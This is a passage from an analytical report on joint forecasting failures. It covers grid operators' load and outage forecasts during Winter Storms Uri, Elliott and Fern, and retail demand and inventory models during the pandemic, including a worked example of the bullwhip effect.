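Across the three areas, 1,045 generating units had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts. FERC and NERC attribute 44% of these incidents to freezing and 31% to fuel problems, nearly all involving gas. A further 21% were mechanical or electrical faults, which became more common as the temperature fell. These are shares of incidents, not of megawatts. For Texas alone, Hartley and colleagues cite ERCOT's classification of the new outages, which attributes 53% to weather, 14% to equipment and 12% to fuel. The two classifications use different categories, but freezing weather is the largest cause in both.

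In 81% of the freezing incidents, the air was warmer than the unit's design temperature, the lowest temperature its owner said it could stand. An operator who checked a perfect temperature forecast against those limits would have expected most of these units to run. The limits often did not account for ice, snow, or wind, which strips heat from exposed pipes.

Texas gas production fell to 70% below its January average on the worst day, mostly because wells and processing equipment froze or their owners shut them to prevent damage. ERCOT's load shedding worsened the shortage. Most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the lists of customers exempt from power cuts, so cutting power to a district could also cut a power plant's fuel supply. But the shortage began before the load shedding. About 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel trouble had already had an outage or reduced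 output by 14 February, before ERCOT disconnected anyone.

### What a better load forecast could have prevented

ERCOT's seasonal figures allow a rough comparison of the errors in its load forecast and its outage assumption. Its most severe scenario assumed 82,513 MW of supply, 67,208 MW of load and 13,953 MW of plant outages, which left 1,352 MW to spare. During the storm, demand exceeded that scenario by about 9,600 MW and outages exceeded it by about 20,000 MW. By this crude calculation, the load forecast accounts for roughly a third of the difference and the outage assumption for two thirds. The same figures imply a shortage of about 28,000 MW, but ERCOT never shed more than 20,000 MW. The discrepancy arises partly because the calculation combines peak load with average outages and ignores customers who cut their use under contract.

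Although forecast errors made up a third of the gap on paper, they did not necessarily cause a third of the blackouts. ERCOT had a nearly correct forecast the day before, but the plants it had scheduled kept failing. Hartley and colleagues found that, until midday on 17 February, the load ERCOT shed closely followed the capacity lost since midnight on the 15th. They also found that demand was close to what ERCOT serves on an August afternoon, but lasted 72 hours instead of about four.

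A better seasonal forecast would have given ERCOT three months' notice, which is too short to build plants but long enough to reschedule maintenance. On 8 February, plants with 3,079 MW of capacity were out of service for planned work. If ERCOT had postponed all that work and all those plants had run through the cold, the worst load shedding would have been about 15% smaller. The actual reduction would have been smaller than that, because some of those plants would have frozen too and ERCOT did cancel 75 planned outages as the storm approached. Better load forecasts could therefore have prevented perhaps a tenth of the load shedding at its worst, and quite possibly almost none.

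Higher forecasts over many years might have done more, by persuading investors or regulators to pay for extra capacity. But extra gas plants of the same design would have had the same frozen instruments and empty pipelines. FERC and NERC estimate in their slides that protecting a few parts, mainly instruments, the small pipes that feed them, and wind turbine blades, could have cut the capacity lost to freezing in ERCOT by 67%.

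Outside Texas, transmission capacity often limited how much power could be delivered. The cold was less severe in the east, so MISO and SPP could import nearly 13,000 MW from grids there. The heavy flows overloaded transmission lines, and SPP's worst load shedding came after MISO cut SPP's imports to protect the lines. ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW. Argonne National Laboratory's *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas* (2021) notes that ERCOT's neighbours had no emergency power to offer, and that the connections were too small to cover a 20,000 MW shortage even if they had.

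### Short records for every part of the system

Planners estimated the worst case for demand, plant failures and gas supply from the recent past, but each number in ERCOT's assessment was based on a different period.

| Quantity | Past data behind it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Normal winter peak | Weather of 2004–2018 | Learned model |
| Extreme winter peak | Winter of 2011 | Learned model, with an assumed worst winter |
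| Plant outages | Three winters, 2017–2020 | Planning assumption |
| Extra outages from gas shortages | Cold spell of 17 January 2018 | Planning assumption |
| Low wind output | Five winters, 2015–2020 | Planning assumption |

The day-ahead forecasts belong with the learned models, though staff chose among them. The outage figure is harder to classify. ERCOT estimated it from data as the 95th percentile of unplanned outages on winter weekday mornings, which is roughly the tenth-worst of the about 190 such mornings in three winters. But the calculation doesn't include temperature, so it gives the same number for a mild morning and a blizzard. That makes the figure an allowance rather than a forecast.

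Planners had considered gas shortages but underestimated them. According to NERC's winter assessment (2020), ERCOT expected enough power even with extreme load and weather-related gas disruptions. The assessment listed both ERCOT and MISO as at risk from extreme weather. Planners also counted gas plants at full capacity whether or not those plants had firm fuel contracts. SPP expected almost 30,000 MW from its gas plants that winter, but fuel problems made more than half of that unavailable at the worst point.

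Storms comparable to Uri were already on record. According to FERC and NERC, December 1983 was colder than Uri on several days in Dallas and Houston, and Houston had its coldest winter in 1989. Argonne National Laboratory describes the weather and the failures of 2021 as extremely similar to those of 1989, 2011 and 2014. Dessler's estimate of one such storm in 75 years is hard to reconcile with two comparable freezes in the 1980s, although the frequency depends on whether storms are compared by lowest temperature, duration or area covered. The planners' window of historical weather was too short, unlike TVA's temperature record, which goes back to 1960.

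Older weather records alone would not have been enough to forecast demand, because Texans heat their homes with electricity more than they used to. *Observations of peak electric load growth in ERCOT* (Skiles, Rhodes and Webber, 2023) compares this trend with winter peaks from 1997 to 2021. A model fitted to data from the late 2010s would still have had to extrapolate to the cold of 1989.

Missing data is the weakest explanation for the plant failures. After the 2011 blackouts, a FERC and NERC report recommended specific protections against freezing. More than 40% of the plant owners and operators in ERCOT and MISO South told the Uri inquiry that they had not adopted specific recommendations from that report or from NERC's later guideline.

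ERCOT also had no scenario that combined extreme load, extreme outages and very low wind. One scenario combined the first two, and another combined very low wind with normal load. Severe cold can cause all three at once, for the same reason that separate programs fail together on difficult inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model. FERC and NERC combined the three using ERCOT's own figures and calculated a shortage of 3,927 MW. During the storm, wind output averaged 3,100 MW while ERCOT was shedding load, above the low-wind scenario's 1,791 MW, but it fell to about 500 MW at one point.

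## Forecast errors across grid operators in the storms of 2022 and 2026

During Uri, the seasonal forecasts were too low but the day-ahead forecasts were nearly right. The reverse happened at PJM during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Demand on 23 December peaked at 136,010 MW, just under the 136,867 MW in PJM's seasonal assessment for a normal winter, but about 9,000 MW above PJM's forecast from the day before. Operators from Texas to the Carolinas also underestimated load. Three years later, during Winter Storm Fern, PJM overestimated load by a similar amount.

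Elliott is the closest any event has come to a direct test of whether models fail together. The storm had reached the central US by 21 December and covered most of the east on 23 and 24 December, so about a dozen operators, each with its own models and staff, had to forecast the same cold within a few days.

### How far each forecast missed

The table gives each error as a share of the actual peak. The PJM figures for 23 December come from PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* and *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (both 2023). Most of the other figures come from S&P Global (2023) and ERCOT.

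| Operator | Date | Day-ahead forecast (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPP | 22 December | – | 47,157 | about −9% |
| ERCOT | 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | −8.0% |
| ERCOT | 23 December | about 71,000 | 73,910 | about −4% |
| ERCOT | 24 December | 64,614 | 65,570 | −1.5% |
| ERCOT | 25 December | 58,262 | 60,870 | −4.3% |
| MISO | 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | −5.6% |
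| PJM | 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | −6.6% |
| PJM | 24 December, morning | 119,745 | about 130,000 | about −8% |

The errors would be slightly larger as shares of forecast load, with PJM's rising from 6.6% to 7.1%. SPP reported a 9% error for its peak forecasts during the storm but did not state whether this was a share of forecast or actual load. Slides by Sotkiewicz list PJM's error for the morning of 24 December as 8.62%, slightly higher than the error implied by the rounded peak in PJM's report.

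Some of the press figures may be unreliable. S&P Global reports that PJM's load peaked at roughly 140,500 MW, 8% above a forecast of 127,000 MW, but the difference between those two numbers is almost 11%. The gap between forecast and peak is the same, 5,883 MW, for ERCOT on 22 December and MISO on 23 December, so one of the two forecasts may have been copied incorrectly. A MISO subcommittee separately described an error of 5.5% as abnormally high, which supports the reported size of MISO's error.

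All but one of these errors are larger than the 3% limit that operators usually aim to stay within. PJM's daily peak forecast missed that target only once between 1 and 23 December. ERCOT's day-ahead forecast is usually higher than the actual load, because ERCOT would rather have too many plants ready than too few. Four low forecasts in a row were therefore unusual.

FERC and NERC pooled the forecasts of eight operators in the worst-hit area, apparently PJM and seven utilities to its south. Each operator had forecast its peak demand four times for 23 December and four times for 24 December, between one and four days ahead. Of these 64 forecasts, 56 were too low. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December. The day-ahead forecasts were generally more accurate than the earlier ones.

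The largest forecast errors followed the cold front eastward, from SPP and ERCOT on 22 December to MISO and PJM on the 23rd. The errors also overlapped, with ERCOT, MISO, PJM and most of the southeastern utilities all forecasting too little load on 23 December. That evening, the combined load of PJM and MISO, which are neighbours, was nearly 15,000 MW higher than they had forecast.

ISO-NE was the exception. It forecast its peak almost exactly, although it had more trouble with off-peak hours.

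### Cold days missing from the data

Several operators blamed gaps in their training data. MISO told S&P Global that no December day in its records came close to the temperatures expected for 23 December. PJM said its model had not been trained on such a combination of a sudden temperature drop, a holiday and a weekend. SPP lacked enough data on extreme wind chill, and its models may also have lowered their forecasts to account for predicted snow and ice that never came. At another operator, temperatures were three standard deviations below the normal December lows.

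These explanations fit a shared gap in past data, but the operators' own choices caused part of it. PJM trained its models on three years of history. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists 31 January 2019 among past cold days, with an average temperature of 0°F across PJM's area and a peak load of 138,100 MW. On 23 December 2022 the average was 5°F, although stronger wind made it feel slightly colder than the 2019 day. A fourth year of data would therefore have given PJM's models a day with similar cold and a slightly higher load. MISO's comparison with past Decembers was similarly narrow, since it left out January 2019, when the temperature fell to −21°F in Chicago, close to MISO's area.

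A longer historical record would still have missed some conditions. In parts of PJM's area the temperature fell by 29°F in 12 hours, while the previous largest drop was 22°F, in 2014. FERC and NERC explain that after such a fast drop, heating systems run constantly instead of switching on and off as they do in load models. The 2019 day also wasn't a holiday.

Weather forecasts were also wrong in places. In Texas, the front arrived several hours earlier than forecast. It reached Houston at about 4 p.m. on 22 December, and ERCOT's load peaked between 9 and 10 p.m. If the front had arrived a few hours later, much of the extra heating would have come after the day's peak. But operators that ran backcasts told FERC and NERC that their load forecasts were still off after they had corrected the temperatures, so the load models also caused some of the error.

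New England's accurate forecast doesn't settle what caused the errors elsewhere. ISO-NE's spokesperson said that New Englanders rely less on electric heating, and that temperatures there were probably closer to normal, which gave the software more comparable days to learn from. Either difference could explain the accurate forecast. With little electric heating, even a model with no such cold in its training data would make only a small error.

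### A holiday adjustment that went wrong twice

People use less electricity on most holidays, and FERC and NERC found that most of the operators expected Christmas to lower load. The usual reduction didn't appear in the severe cold.

At PJM, this expectation entered the forecasts partly through staff judgement. On 22 December, forecasters and dispatchers raised the next day's peak forecast from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW because of the approaching cold. The following morning, load was below that forecast. The forecasters concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so into 24 December. But the cold was still moving into PJM's area, and load climbed all day. PJM had tended to forecast too much holiday load in earlier years and had recently changed its procedures to correct this.

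A software update caused ERCOT to reduce its forecast twice for the holiday. Comparing ERCOT's code with PJM's procedures would have revealed no common fault, yet both lowered their operator's forecast during the same storm. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, many joint failures also came from faults that looked unrelated.

Human judgement is often a safeguard when conditions differ from a model's training data, and it helped at two utilities. Louisville Gas and Electric/Kentucky Utilities (LG&E/KU) and South Carolina's Santee Cooper added a margin to their forecasts for possible errors, and they had the lowest average errors in the group for 24 December. At PJM, staff first adjusted the forecast in the right direction, but then misinterpreted a few hours of low load.

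### Did a shared vendor cause the misses?

Itron's software forecasts about 65% of the peak load served by nine North American grid operators, according to S&P Global. A fault in that software could in principle cause forecast errors across much of the continent at once.

The evidence from Winter Storm Elliott in 2022 mostly suggests that the forecast errors did not come from Itron's software alone. ERCOT's main forecasting system ran on that software, but ERCOT had set those forecasts aside before the worst of the storm and still forecast too little load. SPP, which used systems from General Electric (GE) and Enverus along with its own, had the largest error of the big operators.

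Itron and ERCOT disagree about why the holiday was double-counted. ERCOT attributes the error to an upgrade that went live on 6 December, about two weeks before the storm. Frank Monforte, Itron's director of forecasting solutions, said the software had no fault and ERCOT hadn't had a chance to test the enhancements thoroughly. Both accounts could be right if the new version handled holidays as Itron intended but ERCOT's models still contained an adjustment from the old one. On either account, the problem was specific to ERCOT, and there is no sign that other Itron customers subtracted the holiday twice.

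The evidence for a vendor effect is slightly stronger for GE, because ERCOT used its software as a backup and SPP used it as one of its systems, and these two operators had the largest errors on 22 December. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, wrote that the GE models could use only one weather provider and had larger errors than the Itron models would have had. GE responded that its software can forecast accurately in extreme weather and that it was helping ERCOT configure its system properly.

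Two customers are too few to establish a pattern, though. ERCOT and SPP are also neighbours, and the same front hit them on the same day, so their errors might have been just as similar with different vendors. A proper test would compare each vendor's customers with other operators that had the same weather.

### How the load error met the plant outages

At the start of 23 December, PJM appeared to have a large safety margin of about 31,000 MW, with about 158,000 MW of capacity available for a forecast peak of 127,000 MW. The actual peak was 9,000 MW above the forecast, which reduced the margin to about 22,000 MW.

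Plant failures used up most of PJM's remaining spare capacity. Outages in its area rose from about 13,400 MW in the hour before 5 a.m. to 33,000 MW in the hour before 6 p.m. This 19,600 MW increase was more than twice the load forecast error. By this rough calculation, PJM had only about 2,400 MW left, and some of its neighbours were relying on it for power. PJM had little or no notice in 92% of cases where a generator failed to perform.

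PJM had also assumed that freezing wells would cut Appalachian gas production by two or three billion cubic feet a day, as in earlier cold spells, but the loss was closer to ten billion. On 24 December PJM first estimated that customers who were paid to use less power had cut load by 7,400 MW, but it later put the reduction at about 3,500 MW. These errors made the shortage worse, but neither came from a load model.

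Outages were also the larger problem across the wider region. At the worst moment, unplanned outages that had begun during the storm made 90,500 MW of generation unavailable, according to FERC and NERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023). Mechanical or electrical faults caused 41% of the outages, freezing 31%, and fuel problems 24%. The mechanical and electrical faults became more common as temperatures fell. As in Uri, most of the freezing failures (nearly 80%) happened at temperatures the plants could withstand according to their own documents.

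### Neighbours with nothing to spare

Many operators had counted on their neighbours for help. One utility assumed in its winter plan that it could buy 1,000 MW, and two others projected a shortage in severe cold even after asking customers to cut their use. Before the winter, the southeastern utilities had also simulated sending 12,000 MW from PJM to MISO's southern region in extreme weather. They found no serious problem with the transmission lines, but they did not test whether PJM would have that much power to send.

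On 23 December TVA was the first to run short. It declared the highest level of energy emergency at 6:12 a.m., and emergency power from MISO, PJM, Southern Company and Duke Energy let it keep meeting demand for a few hours. At 9:38 a.m. PJM had to halve its 500 MW contribution because one of its transmission facilities had reached its limit. By 10:31 a.m. TVA had lost 6,500 MW of generation to unplanned outages, and it ordered the first load shedding in its history, about 1,500 MW.

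That afternoon the shortage spread from one utility to the next. At 4:29 p.m. PJM cancelled 400 MW of deliveries to LG&E/KU because its own plants were failing and its load was rising. TVA, still in an emergency, supplied 400 MW instead. It ended this supply at 6 p.m. to avoid cutting off its own customers again, and LG&E/KU began to shed more than 300 MW of load at about the same time.

PJM's net exports fell from about 8,300 MW in the hour before 1 p.m. to 1,500 MW in the hour before 6 p.m. At 5:30 p.m. both PJM and MISO declared energy emergencies. Early the next morning PJM cut its exports to Duke, whose two utilities in the Carolinas soon began shedding load. TVA ordered 5% of its load cut at 5:51 a.m., then doubled the cut 21 minutes later after losing more imports. Early that morning, six operators were at the highest emergency level at once.

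| Utility | Most load shed (MW) | Total duration |
|---|---|---|
| TVA | 3,000 | nearly 8 hours |
| Duke's two utilities in the Carolinas | over 1,900 | about 3 hours |
| LG&E/KU | over 300 | about 4 hours |
| Dominion Energy South Carolina | 94 | 9 minutes |
| Santee Cooper | 86 | 17 minutes |

These maximums came at different times and add up to about 5,400 MW. This was the largest deliberate load shedding in the history of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the eastern US and Canada.

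This sequence fits the fourth route to joint failure, in which trouble spreads through operators' reactions to one another, but the cause was mainly physical. FERC and NERC found that most transfers were cancelled because the seller had lost generation, and only a few because of transmission limits. During Uri, transmission limits had often blocked transfers.

Some grid operators could still get help from areas with spare power. Southern Company received 1,000 MW from Florida and avoided load shedding. PJM called on up to 1,500 MW of shared reserves from its northeastern neighbours.

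### What correct forecasts could have changed

The operators with the largest forecast errors did not shed the most load, which suggests that forecast errors were not the main cause of the blackouts. SPP's forecast was about 9% too low, but its area shed only 29 MW, to fix a local voltage problem in Missouri. ERCOT's was 8% too low on 22 December, but its reserves never fell below 4,052 MW, well above the 2,300 MW at which it declares an emergency. LG&E/KU and Santee Cooper had the best forecasts in their group for 24 December, yet both had to cut off customers during the storm.

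A correct forecast could have given PJM up to about 4,700 MW more power, not far below the total load shed further south. On the evening of 23 December, about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants were available, but it was too late to call on them. Another 1,692 MW was out for maintenance that PJM could have interrupted with 72 hours' notice.

PJM probably wouldn't have called the extra plants, though. Even with a load forecast of 136,000 MW, it would have expected about 22,000 MW to spare. To see the danger, it would also have needed a much better forecast of plant outages. Some of the extra plants would have failed in the cold as well, and to give them 72 hours' notice, PJM would have needed an accurate load forecast by 20 December.

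Fuel may have been a more important link between the forecasts and the blackouts. FERC and NERC found that many gas plants had not arranged fuel in advance, and that no gas was available by the time operators told them they would be needed. Higher forecasts could have led operators to schedule these plants earlier. But gas supply problems accounted for only 20% of the lost capacity, and production in the two main Appalachian gas formations had fallen by 23% and 54%. When total supply is that low, some of the gas bought early for one plant is gas that another customer would have used.

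Better load forecasts might therefore have prevented some, but probably not most, of the load shedding, mainly by giving operators more time. The high demand itself did more harm than the failure to predict it. If PJM's load had matched the forecast of 127,000 MW, PJM could have sent power to its neighbours for longer.

### Fern and the opposite error

Winter Storm Fern brought heavy snow and ice to much of the United States in late January 2026, followed by days of severe cold. On 22 January, PJM forecast a peak of 147,300 MW for the morning of 27 January, which would have broken its winter record of about 143,900 MW, set a year earlier. The actual hourly peak on 27 January was 136,400 MW. Hourly load stayed below 140,000 MW throughout the storm, although momentary load slightly exceeded that level on 29 January.

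PJM's forecasts for 27 January and the days around it were too high, and the forecast for 27 January barely changed as the day approached. The table shows the peak load that PJM forecast for each day, as of 6 p.m. the day before.

| Date | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error (share of actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 137,800 | 134,000 | +2.8% |
| 27 January | 147,200 | 136,400 | +7.9% |
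| 28 January | 144,400 | 136,600 | +5.7% |
| 29 January | 141,400 | 139,000 | +1.7% |
| 30 January | 141,700 | 138,500 | +2.3% |

PJM defends the forecast of 147,300 MW as logical, given what it knew. It compared the coming storm with the record day in January 2025 and added about 2,000 MW for demand growth and another 2,000 MW because the effective temperature, which accounts for wind, was forecast to be 2°F lower. But the effective temperature on 27 January was 6°F higher than forecast. PJM combines forecasts from several weather vendors, but this evidently didn't prevent the error. The weather forecasts were too cold all week, even one day ahead.

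PJM's comparison implies that each degree changes load by about 1,000 MW. On that basis, the warmer weather explains about 6,000 MW of the 10,900 MW error on 27 January and leaves nearly 5,000 MW unexplained.

The next day gives stronger evidence that temperature wasn't the only cause. On 22 January, PJM forecast a load of 140,200 MW for 28 January, based on an effective temperature of 7°F. The actual effective temperature was 4°F, which should have raised load by about 3,000 MW. But load was 3,600 MW below the forecast, so something else reduced it by more than 6,000 MW. Both estimates are rough because they rely on a rounded figure for how much load changes per degree.

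The most likely explanation is that Fern closed schools and offices, which changed electricity demand in addition to the effect of the cold. PJM publishes its day-ahead load forecast by 1 p.m., but schools usually announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., just before the morning peak. PJM receives no standardized data on closures, and the growth of remote work has made them more frequent.

ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that demand in Texas was also lower than originally forecast, for the same two reasons. Cloud cover kept parts of north Texas and the coast slightly warmer than expected, and many schools and businesses closed. PJM and ERCOT run separate models in distant regions, so this is some evidence that weather forecasts and closures caused a shared error.

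Data from two operators isn't enough to establish how widespread the error was, though. MISO bought up to 3,000 MW of emergency power from PJM on 24 January, so it isn't safe to assume a general surplus of power. It isn't clear from the purchase whether MISO's load forecast was too high or too low, because plant failures could also have left it short. The direction of MISO's and SPP's errors would be the most useful evidence on whether Fern caused the operators' forecasts to miss together.

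Fern also shows that forecasts do not always stay too close to past experience. PJM forecast a load well above its record, using weather forecasts that were too cold, whereas the AI weather models in controlled comparisons tended to predict temperatures that were too mild during extreme cold. PJM's training data may also have played a part. If its models still used three years of history, the data included the record load of January 2025 but not Elliott, which had dropped out about a month before Fern.

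Companies that buy power a day ahead in PJM's market bid for less than PJM forecast throughout the storm. Their bids for 27 January peaked at about 137,200 MW, within 1% of the actual peak. Their peak bids for the next three days were 2% to 4% too low, while PJM's forecasts were 2% to 6% too high. On all four days, a simple average of the bids and PJM's forecast would have been closer to the actual peak than the forecast alone. The bids aren't pure forecasts, since buyers can leave some purchases until the day itself, and the average looks good partly in hindsight. But the average benefits from opposite errors, as the French blend did during lockdown.

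PJM's high forecasts contributed to costly precautions but caused no load shedding. PJM had enough generation to cover its own load and reserves and help its neighbours. Besides supplying emergency power to MISO, it sold 400 MW to a South Carolina utility from 31 January to 2 February.

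## Reports and surveys on retail demand and inventory models

PJM publishes its load forecasts, so outsiders can check how far off they were during Fern. Retailers and delivery firms keep their forecasts private. Most of what is known about their models during the pandemic comes from interviews, company blogs and surveys, which rarely give an error rate. Orders and stock levels are easier to find in public accounts and statistics, but they depend on managers' decisions and shipping as well as on forecasts.

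### What companies described in spring 2020

The best-known account is Will Heaven's article for MIT Technology Review, which JL (2020) reposted as *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models*. In less than a week at the end of February, COVID-19 products filled the top ten Amazon search terms in several countries. The searches peaked first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the US. Retailers in these countries therefore faced much the same change in demand, with little time to learn from Italy.

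Heaven describes a company that supplies sauces and condiments to Indian retailers. Its automated inventory system stopped giving sensible predictions when the company received bulk orders larger than any in the system's training data. Heaven doesn't name the company or give the size of the error. The story comes from Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, a consultancy that companies hire to repair such systems and that described automation as "in tailspin". Some models "are breaking" in JL's copy of the article but "no longer working as they should" in the Benton Institute's extract, *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*.

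Fraud detection models were less affected, according to David Excell, the founder of Featurespace, which makes software to detect credit card fraud. People bought fewer expensive things and tried fewer new shops, and those are the purchases that look suspicious. Engineers only had to adjust the models for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. Excell has a product to sell, but his explanation is plausible because cardholders' spending shrank to a part of the range the models already covered, whereas the sauce orders went outside it.

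In the marketing example, Phrasee, which generates advertising copy, had its staff ban phrases such as "going viral" and "party wear" because they would have been tactless. Heaven reports no drop in the accuracy of the model that ranks the phrases, so this is hardly a model failure.

Amazon normally favours sellers who use its warehouses, but Rael Cline, who runs a consultancy for Amazon sellers, noticed that it now seemed to favour those who delivered their own goods. As a result, sellers had to add promised delivery time to the algorithms they use to bid for advertisements, because it had become one of the best predictors of whether a click would lead to a sale. Gizmodo Australia describes toilet paper and bottled water running short at Amazon and one- and two-day deliveries arriving several days late, although algorithms handle most of its logistics. Neither account distinguishes problems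 caused by bad forecasts from those caused by a lack of goods.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* is based on interviews with analytics directors, including some at Ford, the clothing maker Hanesbrands and 84.51°, the data company of the supermarket group Kroger. Companies paused their demand models and relied instead on moving averages or the previous day's shipments. Many kept the automated models running in the background to see how they performed. Lydia Hassell, who oversees more than 100,000 forecasting models at Hanesbrands, began checking their outliers weekly instead of monthly. One consumer goods company used models it had built for hurricanes.

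One manager joked that the company's models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". Those zeros were also a poor record of demand, because a closed shop sells nothing however much its customers want to buy, just as recorded electricity load leaves out customers whose power is off. A model trained on the zeros will forecast too little demand when the shop reopens. Sales records have the same problem when a shop runs out of toilet paper, because they omit customers who wanted some and left without it.

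The interviews also show that retail forecasts erred in both directions. Demand for clothing collapsed while demand for toilet paper soared, so a model that expected a normal month would overestimate the first and underestimate the second. These errors offset each other in a total for all retail, but surplus clothing doesn't relieve a shortage of toilet paper. Analysts therefore have to look for joint failures in retail product by product, for instance among grocers who all ordered too little toilet paper in the same week.

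### Instacart's availability model

Instacart, which sends people into supermarkets to pick customers' online orders, is one of the few companies with published figures. Its model predicts whether an item will be on the shelf of a given store. If the chance looks low, Instacart suggests that the customer choose a replacement. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that a metric for evaluating this model fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March, and recovered to about 85% by June.

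It isn't clear what the 61% measures. Vanian describes it both as how often the model is correct and as a way to evaluate how many items shoppers find. If it is the share of ordered items that shoppers found, part of the drop reflects empty shelves, which a better model could not have prevented. A perfect model could still have helped by warning customers about missing items before they ordered, though many replacements would have sold out too.

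Instacart's main fix was to train the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks. If the old window was four weeks, then one week after shoppers changed their habits, a quarter of the training data would reflect the new habits, compared with 70% for a ten-day window. A shorter window contains less data, but Instacart still had enough because it makes predictions for hundreds of millions of items. A utility has only one load series for its whole area, which may partly explain why retraining on recent weeks improved load models so little during the lockdowns.

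Engineers also retuned the model's settings and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. Instacart built a tool for retailers to report per-customer purchase limits on items, and it tracked these limits in more than 25,000 stores. In a later account, *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, Instacart says that supply disruptions and labour shortages made stock levels change faster than its model could follow.

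### How one busy week becomes a flood of orders

An error in an availability model disappoints a customer, but an error in a reorder model also reaches the shop's supplier, and it usually grows on the way. This is the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than the sales that prompted them, and vary more again at each step towards the factory. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of methods in that field, lists four causes from a 1997 paper by Lee and colleagues. The first is that companies base forecasts on the orders they receive, which a learned model can do without human involvement. The others are that companies order in large batches, react to price changes and exaggerate their orders during shortages.

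Take a shop that sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week, reviews its stock weekly and waits two weeks for a delivery. It forecasts weekly sales with the average of the last four weeks, about the simplest learned model there is. Its target is three weeks of forecast sales, and for simplicity it holds no safety stock. Each week it replaces what it sold and adjusts for any change in the target:

*order = this week's sales + 3 × change in the forecast*

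A shop's customers usually buy 100 packs a week, but one week they buy 200. This raises the shop's four-week average from 100 to 125, so it orders the 200 packs it sold plus three times the increase in the average, or 275 in total. Four weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average, and the shop orders only 25. Its wholesaler uses the same rule but sees only the shop's orders.

| Week | Packs sold | Shop's order | Wholesaler's order |
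|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 275 | 406 |
| 2 to 4 (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 38 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 156 |

In week 1 the factory receives an order for 306 more packs than usual. Only 100 of them replace packs that customers bought. The shop's forecast added 75 and the wholesaler's added 131, because both models treated part of a one-week rise in sales as lasting. In weeks 5 and 6 the factory gets no orders, although customers are buying as much as usual.

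The usual measure of the effect is the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), a multi-author encyclopedic review, gives an example in which this ratio is 7.68 and notes that such amplification is not uncommon. Over the nine weeks in the table, the ratio is about 4 for the shop and 13 for the wholesaler.

Suppose the wholesaler serves ten such shops. A busy week at one shop raises total orders from 1,000 packs to 1,175, while a busy week at all ten raises them to 2,750. Even if the shops bought their forecasting software from ten different vendors, any model that treats the busy week as the start of a trend will increase its shop's order.

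Managers can add to this by over-ordering. A manager who needs 275 packs but expects the wholesaler to deliver only half may order 550. The wholesaler's model then counts the whole order as real demand, which makes its forecast too high.

A claim of joint model failure has to separate model errors from shared shocks and physical limits, and the toilet paper shortage of 2020 involved all three. Supply Chain Digest (2021) cites a rise of more than 700% in demand at retailers, with little change in how much people used, though they used more of it at home. According to Supply Chain Management Review's *What's behind the empty grocery shelves*, the manufacturer Georgia-Pacific estimated that someone who stays at home all the time must buy 40% more. The move from offices to homes was a shared shock. Reading the rest of the surge as lasting demand would have been a model error. Most mills were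 set up to make either household or commercial rolls, and a perfect forecast would not have removed that physical limit. Supermarkets had adequate stock again within eight weeks.

### Did the bullwhip effect grow?

*Impact of COVID-19 on The Bullwhip Effect Across U.S. Industries* (Saricioglu, Erol Genevois and Cedolin, 2025) provides the broadest measurement. Using industry-level data on US manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers, they found that the pandemic significantly amplified the bullwhip effect, though industries responded differently. They suggest that supply chain structure accounts for much of the difference.

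Industry totals are useful here because independent swings in individual firms' orders largely cancel out in them. Amplification in the totals could grow because more firms' orders swung at the same time, which would be a kind of joint failure, or because each firm's orders swung more widely. The totals can't distinguish between these causes, or between orders that a model recommended and orders that a nervous buyer doubled.

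Scarpin, Scarpin and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of COVID-19*, found no increase in the bullwhip effect but did find an increase in the ripple effect, in which a disruption spreads downstream towards customers. They studied airlines, their suppliers and their buyers, and inferred both effects from share prices. Share prices react to much besides orders, and grounded airlines are a poor guide to supermarkets, so the result from Saricioglu and colleagues is better evidence for retail.

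Other sources discuss why firms ordered as they did. *Managing the great bullwhip effects caused by COVID-19* (Zighan, 2021), based on 41 interviews, blames both the sudden change in customers' buying and businesses' failure to anticipate it accurately. *Bottlenecks* (Rees and Rungcharoenkitkul, 2021), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin, puts more weight on precaution. Firms that expected shortages hoarded goods, which made the shortages worse and gave everyone more reason to hoard. A BIS speech the following month describes companies ordering more and earlier.

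The only figure for this kind of panic comes from Yao, a researcher at Lehigh University, who used retail data to study episodes in which many stores order at once, much as depositors rush to withdraw their money in a bank run. Yao estimates that these runs account for about a tenth of the bullwhip effect. The share was probably higher when whole industries feared running out, but the estimate is a reason not to attribute all of the amplification to panic. Forecasts, order batching and promotions also cause a lot of it in calmer times.

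### Too much stock in 2022

In November 2021, Rees and Rungcharoenkitkul described US retailers' inventories as historically low, particularly for bulky goods such as cars and furniture. In 2022, however, Target and Walmart held too much stock, and Amazon had more capacity than it needed.

These companies erred in the same direction in the same year, which is consistent with a shared error. Stock figures alone can't establish one, because at least three causes could produce the same surplus. A shop that sells 100 units a week could end up with 300 too many because its model forecast 130 a week for ten weeks, because its manager added three weeks' stock as a precaution, or because three weeks' worth of goods arrived after their season had ended.

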